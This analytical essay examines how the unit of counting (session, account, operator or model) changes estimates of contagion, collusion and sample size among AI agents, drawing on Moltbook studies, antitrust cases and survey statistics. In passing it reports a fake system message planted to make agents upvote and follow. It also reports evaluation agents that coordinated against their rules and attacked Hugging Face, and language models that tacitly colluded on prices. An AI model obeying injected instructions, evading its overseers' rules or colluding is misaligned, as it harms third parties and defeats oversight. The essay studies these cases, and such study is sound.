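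The same two accounts also published 1,884 posts containing a fake system message meant to make other agents upvote and follow. A cascade analysis of that campaign would count the agents that obeyed the message, but *When Agents Talk* doesn't attempt that count.

### One installation, many affected sessions

Counting sessions can make repeated activity by one agent look like spread between agents. Suppose an OpenClaw installation reads a slogan at 9:00 and saves it to a file. Every half hour, a scheduled job opens a new session, reads the file and posts the slogan. By 21:00 there are 25 affected sessions but only one affected installation.

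The shape of this cascade depends on how the researcher assigns sources. If the 9:00 session is the source for all the others, it passed the slogan to 24 sessions in one step. If each session's source is the one before it, the slogan passed from session to session in a chain of 24 steps. Both descriptions fit the public record. If the same check ran through OpenClaw's heartbeat, it would produce only one affected session.

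Counting by session also makes recovery look more common. Each session stops being active when it closes, and the next is unaffected until it reads the file, so the record contains 25 infections and 25 recoveries. Counted by installation, the agent picked up the slogan once and kept it all day. Sessions are still useful for studying how to remove a harmful instruction, because deleting the line from the file protects future sessions but not necessarily one already running, as with the names that Ash deleted.

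### The reproduction numbers in *Behind the Prompt*

Zerhoudi and colleagues estimated reproduction numbers for Moltbook in *Behind the Prompt*. They searched 370,737 posts from the site's first twelve days for mentions of 47 capabilities. They classed 29 of these as benign (such as GitHub and Python), 11 as dual-use (such as trading and automation) and 7 as risky (such as prompt injection, which means tricking an agent into ignoring its instructions). They found mentions by 18,350 accounts in 1,818 communities, though an agent may mention a capability it cannot use.

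They describe the spread with a susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, in which a unit can become active, stop, and become active again. Let $i$ be the share of units that are active, $\beta$ the rate at which an active unit passes the behaviour on, and $\gamma$ the rate at which active units stop. Then

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i(1-i) - \gamma\, i, \qquad R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

$R_0$ is the reproduction number when almost every unit is still susceptible. Once the active share has settled at a steady level above zero, $di/dt = 0$, so $1-i = \gamma/\beta$ and

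$$R_0 = \frac{1}{1-i}$$

Zerhoudi and colleagues use this formula but replace $i$ with $f$, the share of the 18,350 accounts that had mentioned a capability by the end of the twelve days. For dual-use capabilities, $f$ was 71.7%, which gives an $R_0$ of 3.53. $R_0$ was 2.33 for benign capabilities and 1.26 for risky ones.

In the model, the unit is a community, which becomes active when at least one agent in it mentions a capability, but the estimate of $R_0$ uses $f$, which is a share of accounts. For prompt injection, $R_0$ can be calculated with either unit from the published figures. The 1,586 accounts that mentioned prompt injection are 8.6% of the 18,350 accounts, which gives the reported $R_0$ of 1.09. They posted in 288 of the 1,818 communities, or 15.8%, which would give an $R_0$ of 1.19.

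The choice of population changes the estimates even more. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the three reproduction numbers fall to between 1.09 and 1.39 if $f$ is a share of all 46,872 accounts in the data. They prefer the smaller population of accounts that mentioned at least one capability, because they treat those accounts as the exposed population. But an account can read about a capability without ever mentioning one, so the smaller population leaves out accounts that were exposed and didn't adopt.

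$f$ is probably too high for two further reasons. It counts every account that ever mentioned a capability, while $i$ in the model is the share active at one time, so an account that mentioned trading once on the first day still counts on the twelfth. It also pools different behaviours, so one account's mention of trading and another's mention of automation count as the same contagion, although neither account could have copied its topic from the other.

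The formula gives a number above 1 whenever anyone has adopted the behaviour, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge. Their finding that $R_0$ exceeded 1 in both halves of the period was therefore guaranteed. They argue that the differences between categories are still informative, but each $R_0$ is only $f$ rewritten, so 3.53 contains no more information about spread than 71.7% does.

The same problem undermines the claim that the spread would resist suppression. Zerhoudi and colleagues state that reducing $\beta$ by 30% reduces $R_0$ by 30%, which would lower $R_0$ from 1.26 to 0.88 for risky capabilities and to 2.47 for dual-use ones. Yet they report 2.01 for dual-use capabilities, which is what the formula gives if $f$ falls by 30% instead. $R_0$ calculated that way can't fall below 1, however large the reduction. Under their stated rule, a 70% reduction in $\beta$ would lower $R_0$ to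 0.70 for benign capabilities and 0.38 for risky ones.

### What the estimate assumes about accounts

The calculation treats each account as a separate unit that could catch a topic from any other. Accounts that share an operator break this assumption, which can make the estimate of $R_0$ too high or too low. If one operator ran 3,000 of the accounts that mentioned dual-use capabilities, counting them as one unit would reduce $R_0$ from 3.53 to 2.96. If the operator's 3,000 accounts had instead mentioned only other capabilities, counting them as one unit would raise $R_0$ to 7.0.

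Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether the mentions were independent in time. They shuffled the timestamps 1,000 times, keeping each agent in the communities where it had posted, and compared the real timing with the shuffled versions. The timing of benign and dual-use mentions was unlikely to have arisen by chance (p = 0.005 and p < 0.001, respectively), but chance could easily explain the timing of mentions of risky capabilities (p = 0.993).

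This is the best evidence of spread in the paper, but it doesn't establish that accounts copied one another. One operator posting from fifty accounts in the same minute, or a news story that many agents read, would also produce unusual timing. A stricter test would shuffle each operator's accounts as a block, so that the shuffled versions kept the bursts within one operator. Zerhoudi and colleagues say they can't fully distinguish agents influencing one another from agents configured with similar prompts.

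Rapid growth is weak evidence for the same reason. Mentions of capabilities doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours, but the site was growing quickly too. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily active agents rose from roughly 200 in late January to over 15,000 in early February. Mentions of almost any common topic would have multiplied during that time.

### When a shared cause looks like contagion

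Many agents can change their behaviour together without influencing one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures that spread between agents from correlated decisions, in which independent agents respond to a common signal. It also lists shared models and prompts as a source of correlated errors.

Moltbook's instruction files are a shared cause of this kind. *Form Without Function* compares behaviour before and after each of the six changes to these files, usually over a week on either side. On 8 February, new limits restricted what agents could do in their first 24 hours. The average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. An observer who didn't know about the limits might have thought newcomers were learning restraint from one another. Almost three times as many agents joined in the week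 after the change as in the week before, so part of the fall may come from a different mix of newcomers.

An instruction can also produce what looks like gradual spread. Suppose a new line in the heartbeat file gives each of 10,000 agents a 10% chance of posting a certain greeting at each half-hourly check. About 1,000 will post it in the first half hour, 900 more in the second and 810 in the third, and more than 99% will have posted it within a day. Most of the later adopters will have seen the greeting in the feed before posting it. A rule that attributes each adoption to an earlier post the agent saw will therefore assign a source to nearly all of them, and will reconstruct a huge cascade even though the greeting never spread from one agent to another.

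The shape of the adoption curve offers a clue to whether adoption spread by contagion. In this example, adoption is fastest at the start, whereas contagion from a single source usually accelerates first and slows later. But an update to the OpenClaw software could also produce an accelerating curve, because owners install updates at different times and may hear about them from one another. A change to a hosted model can reach its users quickly even if their scaffolds have nothing in common.

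Changes to agents' instructions can also alter the speed of real transmission. On 5 February, a change to Moltbook's heartbeat file shortened the interval between checks from about four hours to 30 minutes. An agent could then read and repeat a message up to eight times as quickly, even if it was no more likely to repeat it. The data in *Behind the Prompt* cover 28 January to 8 February, which includes this change.

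Researchers can also overestimate the effect of an instruction. On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in m/general, its largest community. Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If those shares describe the same posts as the daily counts, total posting in m/general fell by about 80%, and the lower share accounts for only about 3% of the drop in cryptocurrency posts. A surge in bulk posting on 11 and 12 February, in the week before the change, may explain much of the drop.

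Some shared files, though, carry content between agents rather than acting as a separate cause. Reid and colleagues also describe harmful content that spreads through shared infrastructure, such as a tool registry, between agents with no direct relationship. If one agent adds a harmful tool to a registry and others install it, the tool has passed between them, but a network of replies won't show it.

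### Tests that separate the two

One test compares the time of adoption with the time of exposure. If agents copy what they read, they should be more likely to adopt a behaviour soon after seeing it than just before. If they are following a new instruction, adoption should depend on when they fetched the file, regardless of what they had read in the feed.

Outside researchers have poor data on when an agent read a post and when its instructions changed. They can see an agent's comments but not what it read without commenting, and even a comment is weak evidence that the agent absorbed the post. In *Form Without Function*, a classifier labelled 64.6% of message pairs as having no argumentative connection. The dates of instruction changes are also approximate, because Zerhoudi and colleagues reconstructed them from 41 snapshots in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They date the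 last redesign of the heartbeat file to around 1 March, but the archive captured it on 5 March. Moltbook's server logs could provide much more precise times.

A second test looks at agents that received the same update but saw no earlier adopters, and at agents that saw earlier adopters but didn't receive the update. The percentages in this table are invented for illustration.

| Share of agents that adopted the behaviour | Saw earlier adopters | Didn't see them |
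|---|---|---|
| Received the update | 30% | 28% |
| Didn't receive the update | 3% | 1% |

Here the update raises adoption by 27 percentage points, while seeing earlier adopters raises it by two. A researcher who looked only at agents that had both received the update and seen earlier adopters would find that 30% adopted and might attribute all of that adoption to contagion.

If researchers could identify Moltbook accounts that run their own scripts and never fetch the heartbeat file, those accounts could serve as the group without the update. Researchers could also use OpenClaw installations that don't use Moltbook to see the effect of an OpenClaw update without exposure to the forum.

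Even the two-point difference might not be due to contagion. Agents set up to promote cryptocurrency would do so whatever they read, and they probably also read more posts about it. The platform could test for contagion by hiding a post from a random half of the agents that would otherwise see it, then comparing the two halves. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi et al.) suggests a similar experiment, in which researchers remove posts and track the effects.

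A third test counts only transmissions that cross from one operator to another. In the example with operators A to D, A's private instructions could explain why its ten accounts behaved alike, so only the steps from A to B, B to C and B to D are possible evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger if the operators use different scaffolds and models, since a single update is then less likely to have reached them all. This test needs a reliable list of operators, which Moltbook's one-agent-per-owner records can't supply. It also can't rule out that the operators or their agents were all responding to the same news event.

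### The Flash Crash by trading account

Researchers studied fast interaction between machines in financial markets long before Moltbook. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the price of the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of US shares, fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in 23. A mutual fund company had started an automated program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

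In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed confidential records of every regular trade in the contract, including the buyer's and seller's account numbers. They divided the 15,422 accounts that traded that day into six groups by how much each account traded and how large a position it built up.

| Group | Accounts |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 16 |
| Market Makers | 179 |
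| Fundamental Buyers | 1,263 |
| Fundamental Sellers | 1,276 |
| Opportunistic Traders | 5,808 |
| Small Traders | 6,880 |

Accounts in the first two groups traded regularly while holding small positions. The 16 High Frequency Traders were the most active of these, and the 16th account made far more trades than the 17th.

Selling can spread between accounts through the price. One account's sales lower the price, and other accounts respond to it even if they never trade with the first. The price is a common signal, like Moltbook's instruction file, but it changes with what the participants do. The records show who traded with whom, but a trade doesn't pass selling from one account to another the way a post can pass on a slogan, because the buyer does the opposite of the seller.

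Kirilenko and colleagues compared each group's change in holdings in each second with price changes in that second and the previous 20 seconds. In the later journal version, they report that the High Frequency Traders' response to prices didn't change during the fall in prices, while the Market Makers' response did.

These results depend less on the unit than the counts of traders do. If several of the 16 accounts belonged to one firm, the combined holdings of all 16 would be the same. But the table does not show that 16 firms traded at high frequency. According to the journal version, the researchers grouped accounts partly because of "commonality across certain trading accounts", which suggests that some accounts were related.

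Common ownership could also change which group a trader belongs in. A firm that bought 1,000 contracts through one account and sold 1,000 through another would appear as a Fundamental Buyer and a Fundamental Seller, although it ended the day with no net position. A firm that spread 100 contracts evenly over 20 accounts would appear as 20 Small Traders. Conversely, one account could carry orders from several trading programs, and an analysis by account would treat them as one trader.

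According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, about 250 firms executed E-mini trades between 2 and 3 p.m. that day. Dividing the 15,422 accounts by 250 firms would not give the number of accounts per trader, because the account count covers the whole trading session and some of the firms may have been brokers acting for many clients.

The trade records also omit orders that never led to a trade, so they can't show whether a firm withdrew its offers to buy as the price fell. Outside researchers can't easily regroup the accounts by firm because the US futures regulator ended academic access to the data after Kirilenko and colleagues published their first results, as they explain in the earlier version.

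## How estimates of collusion change with the unit

Knowing which firm is behind an account matters even more in a study of collusion, which is coordination between separate decision-makers that harms a third party or defeats a rule. A researcher who sees several accounts acting together has to find out how many parties were directing them, because a single party can't collude with itself.

Suppose ten seller accounts on a marketplace all raise the price of a phone charger from $10 to $12 within an hour. One operator may run all ten accounts. Ten operators may each have asked the same language model for a price and received the same answer. Or ten operators may have coordinated the increase. Buyers pay $2 more in every case, but the operators are colluding only in the third.

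### Telling one operator, one model and coordination apart

To test whether accounts share a single operator, researchers need evidence of control, such as payment details, access keys or a shared configuration file. Prices are poor evidence, because an operator who wants ten accounts to look independent can give each a slightly different price. Wrongly merging two operators makes real collusion between them look like one party's decision, while wrongly splitting one operator into two makes its ordinary pricing look like collusion.

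To test whether a shared model explains similar prices, a researcher can run the model separately for each seller, using that seller's costs and the public market data, and have it set a price. If it returns $12 every time, the sellers needed no contact to arrive at that price. This test requires the sellers' prompts, which outside researchers rarely have. A change of model may be easier to observe. If three of the ten operators switch models on a known date and their prices then drift away from the others, the shared model probably explains much of the earlier similarity.

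Coordination may leave traces between operators, such as messages or exchanges of private data. Similar prices alone aren't enough to show coordination. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit explains that competitors can behave alike while each works independently for its own advantage. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement must therefore point to additional evidence, such as a motive to fix prices or conduct that goes against a company's own interest.

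Whether conduct goes against a seller's interest depends on the unit. Suppose ten accounts each sell ten chargers a day at $12, and each charger costs the seller $8. An account that cut its price to $11 would sell 30, taking the extra 20 sales from the other nine accounts, and its daily profit would rise from $40 to $90. If ten independent sellers all forgo this gain, they may have an understanding, although each may simply expect the others to match any cut. But the same cut would reduce the ten accounts' combined profit from $400 to $370, so an operator who ran them all would keep every price at $12 without an understanding with anyone.

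### One firm or several in competition law

US competition law depends on the same distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between separate parties that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm acting alone falls under Section 2 and breaks it only if it monopolises a market or threatens to.

In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing, and set it up as a separate corporation. A jury found that the two had conspired against a new competitor. The trial judge had told the jury to consider, among other things, whether the two companies had separate managers, offices, clients, records and bank accounts.

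The Supreme Court overturned the result because a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have the same interests, even when they are legally separate. It compared them to a team of horses under "the control of a single driver". Regal had previously been an unincorporated division of another company, and the Court saw no meaningful change in how it operated once it was incorporated.

Separate account names, passwords and email addresses are like Regal's separate offices. They show how an operator organised its agents, but not that anyone else was making decisions. The Court also considered it irrelevant whether a parent closely supervises its subsidiary, because the parent can take full control at any moment. The same reasoning suggests that an operator who lets ten agents set their own prices, but can overrule any of them, is one decision-maker.

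The analogy has limits. The Court didn't decide what happens when a parent owns only part of another company, and accounts with several backers could raise the same difficulty. The Court also acknowledged that one firm with the combined market power of two can restrain trade as much as the two acting together. So showing that ten accounts have one operator rules out collusion among them, but it doesn't rule out harm to buyers.

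The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) concerned a single company that the league's teams had set up to license their names and logos. American Needle, a hat maker, sued after that company gave the sportswear firm Reebok an exclusive licence. The league argued that the teams acted as a single entity when they licensed their trademarks together.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether an agreement joins separate economic actors with separate interests, and so deprives the market of independent decision-making. Lindsay (2019) describes the case as the converse of Copperweld, where several entities made up one decision-maker. A pricing service that handles many competing sellers through one marketplace account could resemble the football league's licensing company. Researchers counting by account would record one seller and miss any coordination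 among the pricing service's customers.

### Competitors who use one pricing vendor

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters brought a series of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software had enabled landlords to collude on rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

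If RealPage's software is the unit, there is one decision-maker, so collusion is impossible by definition. But RealPage didn't own the landlords, and each landlord had its own rental income to protect, so the landlord is a better unit. Counting buildings would cause the opposite error, because when rents rise together in two buildings that belong to one landlord, a single decision may explain both increases.

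Data was part of what connected the landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software used private information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent decreases. It also alleged that competing property managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' private data when it calculates rents. RealPage could still train its models on private data at least 12 months old, but it would have to remove or redesign features that aligned competitors' prices. These terms leave competing landlords free to use the same software, so the department was not trying to stop them from merely sharing a vendor.

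A federal judge approved this settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). North Carolina's own case continued. In October 2026, a court in Tennessee gave final approval to the separate class settlements with renters, which total $359,925,000. According to Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), three law firms involved in the case, the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and the court had not decided who was right. A dataset of collusion cases therefore shouldn't list the roughly 50 landlords as proven colluders.

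Two appeals courts have considered hotels that used pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled against hotel guests in Las Vegas. It reasoned that rival hotels would break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow the software's prices, but that buying the same software independently wasn't enough. The guests had dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels had such an agreement, and they didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to set another's prices. The hotels had also started using the software at different times over about a decade, which looks more like separate decisions than a joint plan.

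In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a similar case about Atlantic City to proceed. The guests there alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the competing hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels forms the rim. The trial court had found no such agreement in the complaint. But according to Holland & Knight (2026), the appeals court read the complaint as alleging that Cendyn's software processed each hotel's private data together with its rivals' data. Both appeals courts decided only whether the guests had alleged enough to continue, not whether the hotels had colluded.

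A researcher who draws these cases as networks should separate ties to the shared vendor (the hub) from ties between competitors (the rim). Software licence records show each hotel's tie to Cendyn but no ties between hotels. If the researcher links every pair of hotels that share a vendor, the network will have a rim whether or not the hotels had an agreement.

Both complaints also rely on Cendyn's claim that hotels accept about 90% of its recommendations. A high acceptance rate suggests that the software effectively sets the prices, but an average across customers doesn't show that it does so at every hotel. For example, nine of ten equally sized hotels could accept every recommendation while the tenth rejected them all. A hotel might also accept a price because it would have chosen a similar one itself.

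Even the number of accused hotels depends on the unit. The American Antitrust Institute counts six casino-hotels in the Atlantic City case, while A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026) counts nine. The case title names nine companies besides Cendyn, but only five of them do business as a particular hotel. The institute's six include both MGM and its hotel, the Borgata. The nine companies appear to belong to three groups: Caesars, MGM and Hard Rock. If each group controls its own hotels, at most three decision-makers could have agreed on prices.

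The Las Vegas case has the same pattern on a larger scale. The court lists 14 hotel names under five operators, and Caesars operates eight of the hotels. Identical prices at those eight would show that Caesars had a common pricing policy, which is not evidence of collusion.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Court cases seldom measure how much a shared way of pricing raises prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, using data from German petrol stations, where pricing software had become widely available by 2017. They had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, the average size of the changes, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted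 at about the same time.

On average, margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations with local competitors but didn't rise at those without any. If the software only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software. If both adopted it, margins rose by about 28%, but the increase began only about a year later. Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs had learned to avoid competing on price.

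Assad and colleagues use three units: the station, the local market and the brand. They measure adoption and margins at individual stations. Stations compete within local markets, so the effect of two stations adopting together is visible only at that level. A station might also adopt the software because its local market is already changing. To address this, they use adoption across the station's brand to predict whether the station itself will adopt, since a decision at headquarters should depend less on conditions in one town. This works only if the brand didn't make other changes at the same time that affected margins.

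The brand also matters for interpreting the result. If one company set the prices at both stations in a local market, higher margins would reflect its control of the market rather than collusion. If two companies used the same vendor, the software's design might produce similar prices. The year's delay is some evidence against an immediate effect of that design, but it can't show whether anyone at either company intended the result. The study is strong evidence that algorithmic pricing can weaken competition, but weaker evidence that separate parties agreed to do so.

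### Pricing by language models

In a laboratory, researchers can control the number of decision-makers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each model saw the market's past prices and its own results, and could write notes for its later decisions. The models couldn't message one another, and their instructions didn't tell them to collude. They still set prices well above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high those prices were.

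An experiment with two copies of GPT-4 has one participant if the unit is the model, and two if the unit is the simulated firm, each with its own profits and notes. The firm is the right unit for asking whether competition between sellers breaks down. But two copies of one model may raise prices together because they reason in similar ways, so the result doesn't show that models from different companies would do the same.

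The experiment also makes the line between a shared model and coordination less clear. Fish and colleagues found that the models' reasoning mentioned the risk of starting a price war. If each copy keeps its price high to avoid retaliation from a rival, their prices depend on each other without any communication. Economists often call this tacit collusion. In the US, it is not necessarily illegal, because the law requires an agreement.

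There is much less field evidence about language models that set prices. The court decisions and settlements of 2025 and 2026 concern software that recommends rents and room rates, and they contain allegations rather than measured effects. To study language models in the field, researchers would need to know each seller's operator and model, and whether the model could see rivals' prices. Marketplace listings show the prices but usually none of these details.

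### Concentration and false competition

A study may also misjudge how competitive a market was before any collusion. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration using the same sum of squared shares as the effective number of operators, but with each seller's market share in percent.

Ten seller accounts with 10% of the market each give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of $10 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000$. If one operator runs six of them, it has 60% of the market, and the HHI is $60^2 + 4 \times 10^2 = 4{,}000$. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of sellers, which falls from 10 to 2.5 when the researcher counts operators instead of accounts.

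If ten independent operators all used one model, a count by model would give the maximum HHI of 10,000. That figure would describe the market for models, not the market for chargers, because each operator would still keep the profit from its own sales and could still undercut the others.

If their operator passes them off as independent, the six accounts are Sybil accounts and make the market look more competitive than it is. Suppose a buyer asks three of the ten accounts, chosen at random, for a quote. The probability that at least two of the quotes come from the same operator is two in three, and that all three do is one in six. The operator could make one quote look cheap by setting the others higher.

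Sybil accounts can raise an honest competitor's price. Suppose the operator lists its chargers at $14 on all six accounts, and three independent sellers charge $10. A fourth independent seller uses software that matches the average price of the other nine accounts, which is $12.67. If the software counted each operator once, the average would be $11. The fourth seller has coordinated with nobody but charges $1.67 more because the software counts the six accounts as six competitors.

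One operator with many accounts can create false consensus on a forum. Suppose 1,000 accounts vote on a proposal. One operator casts 400 votes in favour, and 600 people cast one vote each, 180 of them in favour. The proposal has 58% support by account but 30% by operator. One party voted 400 times, which a researcher might mistake for collusion among 400 agents. It would be collusion if several operators secretly agreed to pool their accounts.

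### Counting the agents in the Hugging Face incident

People first believed that only one or two agents from OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

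METR counted agent runs, each recorded in one transcript of the agent's actions and reasoning. A run is closest to a session because it had one assigned task. A text search for references to the message board found 1,196 transcripts, which is presumably the basis for the figure of about 1,200. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so a single run probably involved several model instances. Counting instances would then give a total above 1,200, and counting operators would give one, since OpenAI ran all the agents.

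The names the agents chose would have been a less reliable guide. Two separate runs had names beginning with PHASEONE because they had the same task, so a researcher who grouped messages by that prefix would treat the two as one agent.

METR identified two models, an internal OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, but couldn't rule out a small contribution from others. The transcripts that mentioned the board included 1,074 runs of the internal model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% of the two models' runs. METR estimates that it made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Both figures can be right because using the board and joining the attack are different activities. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also gives a figure of about 5% in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but describes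 it as a share of activity. The shares of activity and agents would be equal only if both models' agents were equally active on average.

Whether this was collusion depends on the question. Under competition law, the agents couldn't form a conspiracy among themselves because they all belonged to one company. Reid and colleagues also reserve "colluding" for agents that act across organisational boundaries, so by their definition these agents coordinated but didn't collude. They use the term to describe behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent.

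The run is a more useful unit for research on AI oversight. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they worked together to defeat the rules of their evaluation. Copperweld's reasoning fits this case poorly because it assumes that a subsidiary acts for its parent's benefit, whereas these agents acted against OpenAI's instructions. Researchers can reasonably call this "collusion" if they make clear that they mean coordination between runs.

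It is less clear how independently the runs made their decisions. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for others, which suggests that the runs had individual goals they could give up. But METR reports a researcher's comment that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR didn't investigate whether that training explained their behaviour. If it did, the coordination came partly from a decision OpenAI made before the runs began.

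## How many independent observations the data contain

About 1,200 agent runs cooperated in the Hugging Face incident. If one training decision at OpenAI explains why, the transcripts contain 1,200 records but closer to one independent observation of what such training does. Studies of accounts have the same problem, because accounts can share an operator, a scaffold, a model or a platform's instruction file, and anything they share can make them alike. The thousandth account may then add very little to what the first few hundred showed.

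In 1984, the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* gave this error its name, pseudoreplication, which means treating measurements as independent replicates when they aren't. Suppose someone warms one pond, leaves another alone and weighs 100 fish from each. The 200 weights can show that the ponds differ, but no number of fish can show that warming was the reason, because only one pond was warmed and the two may have differed anyway.

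### The design effect

The statistician Leslie Kish gave survey researchers a simple way to measure how much information they lose when they sample people in groups. If $n$ accounts belong to operators with $m$ accounts each, then

$$\text{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DE}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between operators rather than between accounts of the same operator. It is 0 if accounts with the same operator are no more alike than accounts with different operators, and 1 if accounts with the same operator all have the same outcome. DE is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent observations that would provide as much information as the accounts in the sample.

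Suppose 50 operators run 20 accounts each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.3. The design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the 1,000 accounts give about as much information as 149 independent ones. If half of the accounts support a proposal, a researcher who ignores the grouping would report a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 8.

Collecting more accounts from the same operators barely increases the effective sample size. With 200 accounts from each of the 50 operators, or 10,000 in total, it would rise only from 149 to 165, and it could never exceed $50/0.3$, or about 167. Adding 50 more operators with 20 accounts each would double it from 149 to 299.

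The intraclass correlation depends on the outcome being measured. An operator's accounts might all promote the same cryptocurrency but write posts of very different lengths, so one dataset can have a small effective sample size for topic and a large one for post length.

### Operators of unequal size

When operators run different numbers of accounts, the design effect for the average account depends on the squares of those numbers. If operator $j$ runs $m_j$ accounts, then

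$$\text{DE} = 1 + \left(\frac{\sum_j m_j^2}{n} - 1\right)\rho$$

Suppose one of the 50 operators runs 510 accounts and the other 49 run ten each. There are still 1,000 accounts and 50 operators, but the design effect is now about 80 and the effective sample size is about 12. Leaving out the largest operator would discard more than half of the data but raise the effective sample size to 132. Averaging each operator's accounts and then weighting all operators equally would raise it to about 136. With either method, however, the result no longer describes the average account on the platform.

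The fraction in the formula equals $n$ divided by the effective number of operators, so a researcher can use the formula with only a rough estimate of that number. For the 22,020 agents that Li grouped by name, it was about 1,800 to 3,600. If those groups reflect real operators and the intraclass correlation is 0.3, the agents are equivalent to about 5,000 to 8,700 independent ones, which is still a large sample for most purposes. Common ownership reduces the effective sample size far more when one operator runs most of the agents.

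Posts, like accounts, may not be independent observations. *MoltNet* reports that 57.2% of about a million posts used the fixed format of mbc-20, a token-trading protocol, and that such posts made up 96% of all posts published on 9 February. Those 356,389 posts are good evidence of what filled the forum, but they show very little about how agents write without a template.

### When nearly all accounts run one model

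Suppose that all 1,000 accounts have different operators but run the same model. If a researcher wants to learn how that model behaves across many operators' instructions, the shared model doesn't reduce the sample size. But if the conclusion is about "AI agents" in general, the sample contains only one model, and the accounts are repeated observations of it.

For this case, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 3.3, with $m = 1{,}000$ and an assumed correlation of 0.3 within models. The researcher has to assume the correlation because estimating how much models differ requires at least two models, and this sample has only one. If 950 accounts ran one model and 50 ran another, the researcher could compare the two, but the difference between them still wouldn't show how much models vary in general.

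### How much agents take from their owners

To judge which groupings matter, researchers need to know which layer makes agents alike. Luo and colleagues studied the operator layer by matching 10,659 Moltbook agents to their owners' X accounts and comparing each agent's posts with up to ten of its owner's recent X posts. They excluded the announcements that owners publish to claim an agent. They measured 43 features covering topics, values, emotion and style, such as how often the text mentions cryptocurrency or uses "I".

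Of the 43 features, 37 showed a significant positive correlation between agents and their owners after a correction for testing many features at once. The correlations were small, with a median of 0.068 among the significant ones. The highest were 0.174 for use of capital letters and 0.166 for cryptocurrency. In a sample this large, even a correlation of 0.02 is significant, so the 37 features show that the link is widespread but not that it is strong. Randomly reassigning agents to owners removed the correlations, which suggests that they don't arise just because the same interests are popular among both agents and owners.

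Luo and colleagues argue that agents pick up these traits through everyday use as well as from deliberate configuration. Of the 37 features, 33 remained significant among the roughly 5,300 agents without a public biography. But the owners of those agents may still have edited the private configuration files, which Luo and colleagues couldn't see. The distinction matters little for sample size, because either route would make one owner's agents resemble each other.

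The data also cover only six days, and ten posts give little information about a person. Luo and colleagues state that the owners' posts all came before the agents were deployed, but they collected the most recent posts as of 7 February without excluding those written after deployment. Some owners may therefore have been writing about what their agents did. The benchmark is also doubtful, because Luo and colleagues compare their results with correlations of 0.10 to 0.15 for one person's style across platforms, but the paper they cite for this is about dialogue in films.

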